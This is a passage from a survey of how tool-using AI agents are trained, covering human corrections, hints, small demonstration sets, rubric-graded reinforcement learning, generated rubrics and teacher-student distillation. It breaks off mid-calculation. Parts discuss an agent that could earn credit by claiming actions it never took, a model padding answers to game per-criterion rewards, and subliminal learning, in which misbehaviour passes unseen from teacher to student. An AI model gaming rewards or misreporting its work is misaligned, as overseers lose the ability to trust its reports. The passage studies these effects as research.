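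Two differences may explain why the browser and robot results differ, though neither project tested them. First, the automatic teacher compared better with people in the browser. Gemini 3 Flash was a strong web agent, while the crowdworkers had to cope with unfamiliar sites and an awkward extension. The robot's automatic teacher failed about a quarter of its attempts at tasks that people could demonstrate well. Second, browser actions are easier to copy, since a click works anywhere on a button, while a robot can drop a bowl if its grip is slightly off.

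Kingetsu and colleagues also changed the tasks, for example by moving the objects or asking for a different drawer, to make 57 new ones that had no human demonstrations. The model trained on people's demonstrations of the original tasks failed every attempt at 27 of the new ones. Reinforcement learning alone produced some successes on only 10 of those 27. When the model first trained on generated demonstrations of the new tasks, it had some success on all 27 even before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised its average success rate over the 57 tasks to about 97%.

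## Human corrections and small hand-made sets that a model extends

MolmoWeb's crowdworkers recorded whole tasks, and the student model learned less from their recordings than from the teacher model's. Other projects ask people for much less, such as a choice between two messages or a few dozen hints, and have a model produce the rest. Some have reported large gains, but mostly with models that were already good at using tools.

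### Corrections to single messages

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its open model Llama 3 to use three core tools: Brave's web search, a Python interpreter, and Wolfram Alpha, which answers maths and science questions. Meta started with generated data. Earlier versions of the model wrote requests that needed a tool, such as questions about recent events, and then the calls to answer them. A program ran the calls, and the model wrote an answer from the results. Meta filtered out about 30% of the single-call examples, mostly because the calls wouldn't run or had formatting errors. Fine-tuning on the rest taught the model basic tool-use skills, so annotators had less to correct.

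The annotators then worked through conversations one message at a time. At each step, they chose the better of two messages from the model, or edited one if both had serious problems. The conversation continued from the chosen or edited message. Annotators couldn't rank or edit what the tools returned.

In Yusuf Rossi's conversation with the shop, for instance, an annotator could have chosen a message asking what else he wanted to exchange over one that exchanged the keyboard immediately. That choice would have prevented the later failure without anyone having to write the conversation.

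The annotators' work became harder as the model improved. They started with single requests and moved on to longer conversations, then to data analysis and tasks with several tool calls. Some of the later examples needed more than three steps or involved a tool that returned nothing useful.

Meta had people correct how Llama used three popular tools, and used partly synthetic data for all others, including rarely used ones. It took real functions from The Stack, a large collection of public code, and had Llama write requests to match calls in that code. To generate conversations, it gave several copies of Llama different roles, much as the API-Bank project had done with ChatGPT.

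Reasoning and tool use together made up 5.9% of the human comparisons but 21.2% of the fine-tuning examples, which fits this division of labour. Meta didn't publish results for a version trained without the corrections, so we don't know how much they helped.

### Hints that the agent learns to do without

In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote hints that could fix the same mistake in many conversations, whereas a correction to one message fixes only one conversation. They trained Llama-3.1-70B in three rounds, separately for two benchmarks, ToolQA and OfficeBench. ToolQA consists of questions about databases on subjects such as flights, restaurants and academic papers, with nine tools. OfficeBench consists of office tasks with 20 tools.

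In the first round, the researchers wrote advice for each type of task, including tool descriptions, sample calls and suggested steps. The model did the training tasks with this advice in its prompt, and they then trained it to behave in the same way without the advice. If *s* is the conversation so far, *h* is the hint and *a* is the next action, the aim is

p_new(a | s) ≈ p_old(a | s, h)

The teacher and student are the same model, except that the teacher is given the hint. During training, each section of the advice had a 10% chance of staying in the student's prompt, so that the student would keep attending to new information there.

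In the second and third rounds, the researchers read the trained agent's failed attempts and looked for recurring mistakes. For example, when asked which institutions had contributed to a paper on encryption, the agent listed some of them more than once. The researchers described the mistake and wrote a hint telling the agent to remove duplicates. A model then searched for the same mistake in other attempts and marked where the hint applied. The agent retried those steps with the hint, and its new actions became training examples for a student model that was not given the hint.

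The researchers needed 36 of these corrective hints for ToolQA, which applied to 167 steps, and 24 for OfficeBench, which applied to 96.

| | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama, descriptions of the relevant tools | 66.1% | 17.2% |
| Untrained Llama, advice for the relevant type of task | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| Untrained Llama, all the advice at once | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o, all the advice at once | 92.8% | 89.9% |
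| Trained Llama, no advice, after round 1 | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| After round 2 | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| After round 3 | 97.9% | 90.3% |

Sixty hints are not much writing, but they cover only the last two rounds, which added 6.1 points on ToolQA and 7.5 on OfficeBench. The first round's advice mattered far more. On OfficeBench, it raised the untrained Llama model's score from 17.2% to 89.1%, so the model could already do most of the tasks once someone had explained them. The researchers wrote all the advice and hints themselves and don't report how long this took. They also relied on training tasks with known answers to find the failures.

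The main benefit of training was a shorter prompt. On ToolQA, the final agent read about 5,600 tokens per task, compared with 75,000 for untrained Llama with all the advice. This saves a lot of money if the agent runs thousands of times a day. For a rarely used tool, it would probably be cheaper to add the hint to the tool's description, like the notes Rai tested.

In a separate test with new types of ToolQA question, the trained agent scored 86.4%, compared with 87.1% for GPT-4o and 74.7% for untrained Llama with all the advice. The agent's training therefore carried over to new questions, but these used the same nine tools. Alakuijala and colleagues expect the method to work best when new tasks share tools with the training tasks.

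### 312 recordings and nine alternatives for each step

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) started with a small set of human demonstrations. Two people recorded 312 short tasks on Windows computers in one day, at about three minutes each. At $15 an hour, this work would cost about $234.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thought to explain each recorded action. It then looked at the screen the person had reached at each step and suggested nine other actions. If the person had saved a document through a menu, for example, Claude might suggest the keyboard shortcut. These suggestions were not executed, and the next step continued from what the person had done. This turned the 312 recordings into 27,000 training examples, about 90% of them with actions from Claude.

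He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on this data and tested the result, PC Agent-E, on 141 Windows tasks:

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human recordings, with thoughts added | 17.2% |
| 3,120 of Claude's own attempts at the same tasks | 26.2% |
| 312 human recordings and 2,808 of Claude's attempts | 26.9% |
| 312 human recordings, with nine alternatives per step | 36.0% |
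| Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself | 32.6% |

The human recordings alone added only about three tasks. (*OpenCUA* also reports that a model trained on raw recordings, without added reasoning, completed only 4.4% of OSWorld's tasks.) The human recordings apparently helped mainly by leading Claude to useful screens. Each suggestion started from a point that a person had reached successfully, so errors couldn't build up as they can when Claude attempts a whole task.

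The comparison with Claude's own attempts is less fair than it looks because He and colleagues used all ten attempts at each of the 312 tasks, including the failures. Claude completed only a third of the test tasks, so many of its training attempts probably failed too. Toucan's and MolmoWeb's pipelines are designed to remove such failures, and that filtering might have narrowed the gap.

The method is still much faster. Generating the suggestions took about three hours, while running Claude's 3,120 attempts took about 900 hours on the same hardware.

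Over 90% of the recordings had at most 15 steps, which also left PC Agent-E with trouble detecting when a task was complete. Raising the step limit from 30 to 50 lowered its score from 36.0% to 31.4%, because it sometimes carried on after finishing and undid its own work.

### LIMI's 78 examples

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an even smaller set in *LIMI*. They make the much bolder argument that agents need a few carefully chosen demonstrations, not a large amount of data.

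The set has 78 requests for software development and research. Sixty came from real work by developers and researchers. GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and four PhD students checked the quality of requests written this way. Four PhD students then worked with GPT-5 on each task until it succeeded. People chose the tasks and guided the work, while GPT-5 wrote the reasoning and tool calls. The examples average 42,400 tokens.

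Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, on these examples and on three existing data sets. The last column averages their published scores on seven other tests of coding and tool use:

| Training data | Examples | AgencyBench | Seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% | 45.6% |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2% | 43.5% |
| AFM web tasks | 7,610 | 36.7% | 32.4% |
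| AFM coding tasks | 10,000 | 47.8% | 38.0% |

The gain on AgencyBench is very large, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, comes from the same research group, and covers the same two kinds of work as the training data. Some of the training requests came from the group's own papers, including the one behind the DynToM data set, which one of the test tasks uses. The paper's example of a good demonstration is a request to build the board game Gomoku, which is also a test task. These overlaps don't prove that the model trained on test tasks, but the paper describes no step to remove them. By contrast, He and colleagues excluded recordings whose tasks closely resembled those in their test.

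On the seven other tests, the gain was 3.4 points. The paper reports a larger one, from 43.0% to 57.2%, but its averages also include AgencyBench's three measures. (The published scores actually give 54.0% for the trained model.)

The comparison with larger sets is also weak evidence that fewer examples are better. Training on two of the three sets made GLM-4.5 worse at AgencyBench, so those sets were a bad match for the model or the test. The worst result came from CC-Bench, which has only 260 examples. Its creators recorded them in Claude Code, while Xiao and colleagues used another command-line program, SII CLI, for both LIMI's examples and AgencyBench. Some of LIMI's gain may therefore come from learning to use SII CLI.

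The seven other tests support this explanation. Without SII CLI, the untrained model averaged 48.7%, higher than the trained model's average with it. Training raised the average only to about 50%. On τ²-bench, the score rose from 32.0% to 40.0% on airline tasks but fell from 52.6% to 49.1% on shop tasks.

### How much the base model already knew

GLM-4.5's developers had already built it for coding and agent work, and Xiao and colleagues note that those developers relied heavily on large-scale generated data. LIMI's 78 examples therefore supplemented a large synthetic set rather than replacing one.

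PC Agent-E's results also depended on the base model. The same 27,000 examples raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score by 21.1 points but a 7-billion-parameter version's by only 1.4, from 5.0% to 6.4%. In 50 of the attempts where the larger model had succeeded only after training, He and colleagues found that it planned better and noticed more of its own errors, but they saw no significant improvement in its knowledge of software or the accuracy of its clicks. The smaller model lacked that knowledge and accuracy, so better planning didn't help it much.

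*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in mathematics, where the smallest fine-tuning sets work best with larger models. Training on LIMI's data raised the smaller GLM-4.5-Air's AgencyBench score from 17.0% to 34.3%, but even that model has 106 billion parameters.

A small training set can also be built without human demonstrations. For *daVinci-Agency* (2026), experts picked nine software projects, and a program found chains of up to five related pull requests in each. GLM-4.6 carried out the work and graded its own code against the developers' actual code. Training GLM-4.6 on 239 of these long examples raised its average over six tests from 44.1% to 47.5%. On Toolathlon, it completed 25 of the 108 tasks, up from 17.

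GLM-4.6 was trained on its own successful work rather than a stronger model's. Meta found that training its largest Llama 3 model on its own code didn't help until programs tested the code. In *daVinci-Agency*, the developers' real changes provided a similar check. The same 239 examples raised the averages of three smaller Qwen3 models by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, which may be because the smaller models knew less or because the examples suited GLM-4.6 better.

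Two sets of about 60,000 and 66,000 examples from other projects lowered GLM-4.6's average to 28.1% and 37.3%. A set of only 2,786 examples from the same pipeline, each with a single pull request instead of a chain, lowered it to 31.5%, so size wasn't the only problem. Fine-tuning a strong model on unsuitable examples can evidently make it much worse, and a small set may have an advantage because it changes the model less.

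More examples can help when they suit the model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained coding agents on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 trajectories. Going from 500 to 1,000 reduced the model's prediction error by about 12.7%. Choosing the best trajectories instead of random ones reduced it by less than 1%, but this reduction rose to 3.6% at 2,000 trajectories. These figures measure how well the model predicts good trajectories, not how many tasks it completes, so they don't directly contradict LIMI. Developers still use large sets. For example, *Davinci-Tool* (October 2026) fine-tunes its model on 30,395 demonstrations.

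### Tools outside the seed set

PC Agent-E was trained only on Windows, but it also improved on OSWorld's Linux tasks. Its score on feasible tasks rose from 4.4% to 10.9%, or from about 15 tasks to 37. On the 30 impossible tasks, where the right answer is to give up, its score fell from 86.7% to 63.3%. The untrained model probably scored well on those because it gave up readily. The gain on feasible tasks is fairly good evidence that planning skills carry over to another operating system, although both systems have windows, menus and a mouse.

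It is less clear whether an agent trained on a small set can cope when the tools themselves change. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with larger training sets by renaming the tools and changing nothing else. In a simulated shop, one fine-tuned model's score fell from 61.2% to below 5%. In a simulated household, fine-tuning had raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46% to 51%, but with renamed tools the fine-tuned model scored about 37% and the original about 50%.

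Most fine-tuned models in the second group of tests still did better than untrained ones after the renaming, so they had learned some real skill too. Gu and colleagues suggest giving each tool more examples, perhaps by splitting long tasks into shorter ones that each focus on one tool. That would be hard with 78 examples. A developer could instead have a program rename the tools in a small dataset, as Lv and colleagues did with part of their data.

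Renaming tools can't supply knowledge that the base model lacks. The Windows test included 42 tasks in LibreOffice, an office suite. The untrained model completed none, Claude completed one, and PC Agent-E completed two. LibreOffice is widely used, so a specialist program could easily be harder. If the model that suggests alternative actions doesn't know the program, nine suggestions per step won't help much. The knowledge then has to come from a person or from good documentation.

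## CoreCraft, where experts write the tasks and the grading criteria

Experts can help train an agent without demonstrating anything. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) had experts write the tasks and grading criteria, and let the agent produce its own trajectories through reinforcement learning. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells expert-made data to AI developers.

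In CoreCraft, the agent works in customer support for an imaginary online shop that sells computer parts. Training there made the model better at the shop's tasks and at tasks with hundreds of tools it had never practised with. Mehta and colleagues did not train a second model on generated tasks, so it is still unclear how much the experts contributed to these improvements.

### The shop and the people who filled it

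The shop has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, support tickets and warranty policies. The agent has 23 tools for searching and changing these records, such as one that processes a return and one that checks whether parts are compatible. Every attempt runs in its own copy of the shop, so a return the agent processes appears in its later searches but doesn't affect other attempts.

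Experts designed the tasks and wrote a rubric for each, and annotators filled the database with records that fit together. Other experts read the agents' attempts and looked for patterns in the failures. Surge AI describes this as growing an environment. Once the basic structure exists, people add records and tasks based on their own experience of the work.

The records are deliberately untidy. Some are incomplete, some timestamps conflict, and a search returns at most ten results without warning that there are more. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models in the same shop before anyone trained a model on it. In one task, a customer asks about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spells "VortexLabs". Three models searched with the space, found nothing, and reported that the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5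 had the same problem but tried other searches.

### One task and its 16 attempts

In another task, which Surge AI published with several models' attempts, a customer called Jillian Reaves has a new computer whose cooling system won't start. An employee asks the agent to search the shop's help articles for known problems and to check whether the warranty still covers her and whether she can still return the computer. The shop accepts returns for 21 days after delivery, and the task is set on December 1.

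The order tool returns the status "delivered" but no delivery date. Gemini 3 Flash apparently took a date from the shipment's ID, ship-251105-676, and told Reaves that her 21 days had run out on November 26. GPT-5.2 called a second tool to get the missing date, which was November 13, so Reaves had until December 4.

Both models could write a perfectly polite email, so a grader needs to know which facts to look for. In one of Mehta and colleagues' examples, a criterion requires the reply to identify that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card. A rubric in the same style for Reaves's task might require the reply to:

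1. give the delivery date as November 13
2. say that she can return the computer until December 4
3. say that the 36-month warranty still applies
4. name the relevant help article.

During training, the agent makes 16 attempts at each task. A model then reads the final reply from each attempt and marks every criterion as met or not. The reward is

r = (criteria met) / (criteria in the rubric)

With this rubric, a reply that gets only the warranty right earns 0.25, and one that misses only the help article earns 0.75. (Missing the article is easy. Claude Opus 4.6 tried six searches, including "cooling fan not starting", and found nothing, though "cooling" alone would have worked.)

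GRPO then compares the attempts with each other. Suppose four attempts score 1, eight score 0.75 and four score 0.25. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.27, so the three scores become +1.15, +0.23 and −1.61. Training makes the perfect attempts much more probable, the near misses slightly more probable and the poor ones less probable. With an all-or-nothing reward, the near misses and the poor attempts would get the same score, and the agent would learn nothing from a task on which no attempt was perfect.

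The tests are stricter than the training reward, because a task counts as passed only if the reply meets every criterion.

The weakest part of this design is the judge. It scores the final reply, so an agent that claims to have processed a return might get credit without having done so. τ-bench's program would catch this because it compares the databases. Mehta and colleagues argue that specific, factual criteria make the judge reliable, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. On a later Surge benchmark of programming tasks, summarised on Surge AI's *Research* page, three model graders each agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. At that rate, if errors were independent, a grader would match a person on all four of Reaves's criteria only about half the time.

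### From 23 tools to 604

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM-4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters. It went through 1,000 tasks once, which makes 16,000 attempts.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, 150 held-out tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| τ²-bench, shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL, simple calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |

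The first gain is about 17 tasks, enough to put GLM-4.6 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, whose pass rate was 33.49%. But the held-out tasks come from the same shop as the training tasks, so this result mainly shows that the model had learned to work in that shop. The shop in τ²-bench uses different tools, but the work is similar.

The Toolathlon result is the best evidence of general skill, because Toolathlon's 604 tools serve very different work, such as managing servers and grading coursework. Mehta and colleagues ran all 108 tasks three times. After training, the number of tasks the model solved at least once rose from 32 to 38, while the number it solved every time rose from 10 to 19. Training therefore did more to make the model reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes than to help it solve new ones.

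The trained model also took more turns per task, 33.2 instead of 27.9, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough checking. This would fit with what Reaves's task rewards. An agent that learns to look up a missing date rather than guess can apply that habit to any set of tools. The breakdown by category covers only the trained model, so it doesn't show which kinds of work improved most. That model passed 37.8% of attempts at data analysis and finance tasks and 8.3% of attempts at tasks in Notion, a note-taking application, but there were only four Notion tasks.

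An agent evidently doesn't need to practise with every tool it will use. Training with 23 tools was enough to improve GLM-4.6, but that model already made over 90% of BFCL's simple and parallel calls correctly, so 23 tools might not be enough to train an agent from scratch.

Surge has since reported similar transfer in other kinds of work. In one study, training on 363 office tasks that involved no programming raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, by 5.7 points. In another, the company trained Kimi K2.7 on 1,465 tasks about professional documents. The model then earned at least 90% of the rubric's points on 32.7% of tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, up from 19.5% before training.

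### When more tools help

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, measured how the best number of tools depends on the number of tasks. The researchers had a model write 64 applications with 10,472 tools and 458,752 tasks, then fine-tuned 849 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on different selections of successful trajectories.

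The 9-billion-parameter model did best with eight applications when it had 64 to 512 tasks, and clearly best with all 64 applications when it had 4,096 or more. Szot and colleagues suggest that with few tasks, a student model gains more from concentrating on a small set of tools. CoreCraft's 1,000 tasks fall between these two ranges, so setting them all in one shop may have done little harm. However, eight of Apple's applications contain roughly 1,150 tools, and the study didn't test anything as narrow as one shop with 23.

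They summarised the results in a formula for a model's score on new tools, on a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (the best result observed):

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A · S · D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

Here *A* is the number of applications, *T* the number of tasks per application, *S* the number of different starting databases for each task, and *D* the amount of data in each database, most of it irrelevant to the task. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. The first factor sets a ceiling, and the second determines how close the model gets to it. Writing more tasks for the same applications brings the score closer to the ceiling but can't raise the ceiling.

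The formula predicted the results of the most expensive quarter of training runs with an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the total number of tasks.

Since *A*, *S* and *D* are multiplied together, doubling the data in each database has the same effect as doubling the number of applications. If this holds more widely, it could help explain CoreCraft's results, because the shop has few tools but thousands of connected records. This is speculative, since Szot and colleagues chose the form of the equation and tested it only on data from their own pipeline, with fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

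The mix of data also seems to matter less for larger models. One training set covered 64 applications with varied databases, and another covered 32 applications with more tasks in each. Both contained 32,768 tasks. On AppWorld, a test whose tasks often involve several applications, the more varied set raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 38.4% to 45.0%, but the 27-billion-parameter model's only from 73.8% to 74.1%. GLM-4.6 is much larger than both models, so the mix may matter little for it too.

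### Whether the experts made the difference

Mehta and colleagues suggest that three features of CoreCraft explain the transfer: varied and difficult tasks, expert-written rubrics, and realistic work. A shorter workshop version, *Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026), attributes the transfer to these features outright. The longer paper says only that the results are consistent with this explanation, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. It leaves comparisons with synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or a less complicated database for future work.

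Surge also has a commercial interest in the answer. Surge AI's *Frontier Data for Enterprise* page offers companies training tasks, rubrics and custom environments.

Other evidence suggests that a gain of this size doesn't require expert-written tasks. GLM-4.6 gained 7.4 points on Toolathlon from *daVinci-Agency*'s pull-request examples, whose tasks weren't written by experts, compared with 6.8 from CoreCraft. The pull-request examples did follow real developers' work, so realism may still matter.

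Expert-written tasks can have faults too. In one CoreCraft task, a customer who wants a graphics card adds, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." GPT-5 took this as a request to change the account name, which Surge counted as a mistake. Surge admits the sentence is ambiguous on its own, but argues that the agent should have worked out from the context that the customer was Sarah Kim. In training, a rubric based on Surge's reading would penalise an agent for a fairly reasonable interpretation.

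### Rufus-Air's generated applications

In September 2026, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon reported comparable gains without any expert-written tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes their eight-stage training process, which includes one stage that teaches general tool use. For that stage, they adapted the applications that Wang and colleagues had generated for *Agent World Model*.

They first discarded tasks that neither a strong model nor the student ever solved, since these might have been impossible. They then discarded tasks that the student solved either reliably or never, leaving about 2,000 of the original 10,000. In one application, the agent has to make a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. A program checks the database at the end and scores the attempt 1 or 0.

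| | CoreCraft | Rufus-Air, general tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 1,000, by experts | About 2,000, by a model |
| Tools | 23 in one shop | About 35 in each application |
| Reward | Share of criteria met, according to a model | Pass or fail, according to a program |
| Attempts in training | 16,000 | About 209,000 |
| Starting model | GLM-4.6 (357 billion parameters) | GLM-4.5-Air-Base (106 billion), after four earlier stages |
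| τ²-bench, shop | 68.7% → 76.1% | 74.0% → 83.8% |
| Second test of tool use | Toolathlon, 18.8% → 25.6% | MCP-Atlas, 35.0% → 42.8% |

Rufus-Air gained 9.8 points on τ²-bench's shop tasks and 7.8 on MCP-Atlas. This is good evidence that training on generated tasks can also build skills that carry over to new tools. It doesn't show that generated tasks work as well as expert-written ones, because the two experiments differed in almost every other way.

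The starting models had different strengths. Rufus-Air's starting model had already trained on about 3.6 million examples of agent work, including Toucan's. It then made 13 times as many attempts in this stage as GLM-4.6 did in CoreCraft, so it might have gained more from any reasonable set of tasks. The simulated customers could also have differed. Chang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the customer when they measured the 9.8-point gain, but used a newer model for their final results. They warn that the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The projects have no other benchmark in common.

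A reward computed by a program is hard to game, but it can only grade work that changes the database, while a rubric can also cover the contents of an email. However, giving credit for each criterion can encourage padding. In an earlier stage that trained the model to follow instructions, Chang and colleagues used about ten criteria per prompt, some of them optional, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers to satisfy as many as possible. They then kept only the essential criteria and required the model to meet all of them.

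Other developers are generating business environments. *AgentMercury* (2026) trained small models in them and reports gains of 0.2 to 5.9 points across eight kinds of office work that the environments weren't built around. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) generated thousands of professional environments, with an agent writing the tasks and a further process refining the rubrics.

### Generated rubrics compared with expert ones

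Handshake AI, another company that supplies expert data, has tested how well generated rubrics agree with expert ones. In its method, which Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe, a model drafts five rubrics for a question. A program tries each criterion on answers from a strong model and a weak one, and calculates

edge = (share of strong answers that pass) − (share of weak answers that pass)

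If 80% of the strong answers and 30% of the weak ones meet a criterion, its edge is 0.5. The program keeps the draft with the highest average edge. The model then adds criteria for anything the draft missed, and the program removes any criterion with an edge below −0.1, because weak answers meet it more often than strong ones.

Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models using the generated rubrics, then again using the experts' rubrics. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average over four benchmarks was 0.428, so the two kinds of rubric often produced different rankings. Part of the disagreement probably comes from errors by the judge, and two experts wouldn't write identical rubrics either. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared the text of generated and human-written rubrics and found that models captured the general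 aim but missed many of the detailed clinical criteria that people had written.

Generated rubrics can still be useful for training, even though their correlation with physicians' rubrics on health questions was only 0.388. Tkachenko and colleagues used generated rubrics to train a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 of these questions. Its score on new questions, graded against criteria written by physicians, rose by 20.5% relative to its starting score.

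Tkachenko and colleagues didn't train a model on the physicians' own rubrics, so we don't know how much performance is lost by using generated ones. The questions also required no tools. They recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, which they expect to take far less time than writing them. Their employer, Handshake, would benefit from that advice, since Barber and Denain list it with Surge among the established data providers, but the advice is also sensible given the correlation of 0.428.

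### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair test would train copies of one model in CoreCraft's shop, with four combinations of tasks and rubrics:

| | Rubrics by experts | Rubrics by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks by experts | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Tasks by a model | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Every version would have the same number of tasks and attempts, the same judge and the same computing power. Comparing version 1 with version 3 would measure the effect of the experts' tasks, and comparing it with version 2 would measure the effect of their rubrics. The researchers would also have to match the tasks by how often the model succeeds on them before training, because expert-written tasks might help only by being harder, and a program can select generated tasks for difficulty.

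The final tests should come from other groups, as Toolathlon and τ²-bench do. Each version would also need several training runs. Even before training, GLM-4.6's score on Toolathlon had a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs. A single comparison could therefore easily miss a real difference of two or three points between versions, or show a false one.

At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees described, 1,000 expert tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. A fifth version could spend the same amount on generated tasks in many more applications, with experts checking a sample, so that developers could compare the two uses of the money. The generated tasks might produce better results than the 1,000 expert tasks even if the agent learned less from each one.

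## What a student model takes from the model that taught it

CoreCraft's agent learned from its own attempts, but most of the generated data in earlier projects came from teacher models. A teacher model can demonstrate only what it can do. It may also pass on habits that nobody can see in the data, and its owner may prohibit competitors from training on its output.

### Tasks that the teacher never solves

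Suppose a teacher makes 16 attempts at each task, each attempt costs $0.60, and the developer keeps only the successes:

| Teacher's success rate | Successes expected in 16 attempts | Chance of at least one | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | over 99.9% | $1.20 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 81% | $6 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 15% | $60 |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | No success at any price |

A task that the teacher solves one time in ten is still usable, though each success takes about ten attempts. The student may become better at the task than the teacher, because it learns only from the successes. A task that the teacher never solves provides no correct examples, and some of the failures may be mistaken for successes. AgentSynth's verifier accepted 12% of near misses, so if all 16 failures were near misses, about two of them would enter the training set as successes.

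This limit probably matters most for rarely used software, which a teacher is less likely to know.

A teacher that solves more tasks doesn't necessarily produce better training examples. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compares several teachers using 8,100 successful trajectories from each, all on the same set of tasks. The students trained on trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest solver, performed best. However, the comparison leaves out tasks that only a strong teacher can solve, which removes that teacher's main advantage.

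By contrast, in *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), an agent that uses tools to answer questions about images scored 34.1% without training, 37.6% with an open Qwen model as the teacher and 39.8% with GPT-5. These scores come from a single evaluation on a tenth of the test questions.

### How a student can pass its teacher

MolmoWeb's agent learned by imitation and stayed below its main teacher on all four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning doesn't limit a student to its teacher's level, because the student learns from its own attempts. If both models solve a task one time in ten, reinforcement learning can train the student to solve it most of the time.

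This method needs no teacher, but it does need tasks, an environment that can handle thousands of attempts, and a reliable way to check the results. The model must also succeed some of the time at the start, which is one reason to train it by imitation first.

The check also has to be independent of the teacher, because a student can't show that it is better than its teacher if its score measures agreement with the teacher. Laskar and colleagues trained six Qwen3 models with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning did best in 15 of the 18 cases where the test and the training examples came from the same data set. Reinforcement learning did best in 29 of the 54 cases where they came from different data sets, but its average advantage over fine-tuning was under a point. The reward in this study compares each call with a reference call, and models generated at least two of the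 three data sets.

Live tools give a more independent check. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) reports that, for three of four models, reinforcement learning with live tools beat fine-tuning on the same data across all three benchmarks. Replacing the model that generated the data made almost no difference.

*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) compares a student computer-use agent with its teacher, GLM-5.2. On new tasks in the project's own environments, the teacher succeeded 37.9% of the time and the student 37.3% after imitation. After reinforcement learning, the student's score on these tasks fell to 36.0%, but its net gain over the original model on outside tests rose from 93 tasks to 129.

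Reinforcement learning also reduced a problem that imitation had introduced. After fine-tuning, 24.3% of the student's attempts included an extremely long message, compared with 7.4% of the teacher's. Reinforcement learning cut the student's rate to 9.1%.

Other students have outperformed their teachers. In Kingetsu and colleagues' robot test, reinforcement learning enabled the student to far outperform the automatic teacher. In *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student beat its 32-billion-parameter teacher on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. That student chose its own actions while the teacher guided it, so the method combines practice with imitation. The teacher also had no special training for the site, which made it easier to beat.

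Reinforcement learning seems to be better at making a student reliable than at teaching it something new. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate on a single attempt by 1.2 points but didn't change its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. CoreCraft's results on Toolathlon had a similar pattern. If neither teacher nor student can do a task, the student therefore still needs other help to learn it, such as a human demonstration, a hint or an easier version of the task.

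### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire traits that the teacher's examples don't seem to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the method and repeat part of it:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
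2. A filter removes any answer that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student trained on numbers the teacher wrote often names the teacher's favourite animal as its own. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was code or written reasoning, and when the teacher's trait was a tendency to misbehave.

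In the repeat experiments, one Qwen student named a particular politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary copy of the model. But some students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, and a third model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose both models start with the same parameters and the teacher's trait changes them by a small amount δ. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each parameter. A small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between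 this direction and the teacher's own change is

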